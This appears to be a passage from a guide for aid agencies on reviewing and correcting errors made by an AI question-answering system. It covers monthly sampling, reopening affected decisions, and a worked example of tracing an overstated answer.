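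They should then tell everyone who received a faulty answer and ask where the answer was used, since people paste answers into reports and emails. Fixing the software doesn't undo decisions already made, such as one that took away a family's place in a shelter. If a faulty answer influenced a decision about a person, someone who didn't make that decision should check it against the original records. If the error could have changed the outcome, they should reopen the decision and tell the person affected.

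### A version for a small agency

An aid agency with few staff can't do all this, but about a day a month is enough for a useful part of it. The simplest way to reduce the work is to forbid the use of answers in decisions about individuals, since errors in those decisions are the hardest to correct. The agency then needs one person in charge of errors, with permission to read the transcripts, and a deputy who can switch the system off when that person is away.

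Each month this person reviews ten random answers and ten about violence, medicines or access to aid. At the 11 minutes per answer given in the sample review form, this takes under four hours. They also rerun the same 20 questions after any change to the model, the prompt or the search. Staff can report a problem by pressing a button beside the answer, which also keeps the text from being deleted automatically. A spreadsheet is enough for recording the findings, as long as it refers to documents by number and contains no names.

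Such a small sample will find common faults but not rare ones. If 5% of answers are wrong, ten random answers have a 40% chance of including at least one error. If 60 random answers over six months contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5%. Agencies that use the same software can learn more by sharing descriptions of faults, which they can do without sharing any records.

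Suppose the reviewer finds the answer saying that a generator failure was the only reason the east clinic stopped night deliveries. The log shows that the model received the June evaluation but not the midwife's transcript, because the programme officer isn't allowed to open it. The permissions therefore explain why the answer leaves out the transcript, but the model added the word "only" even though the evaluation didn't rule out other reasons.

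The reviewer adds a short note about the danger on the roads, without mentioning the midwife. They add the question to the fixed set and search the log for other answers that cited the same passage. They find two. A colleague has pasted one of them into a funding request for a new generator. The colleague corrects the request and adds the cost of safe transport for the night staff.
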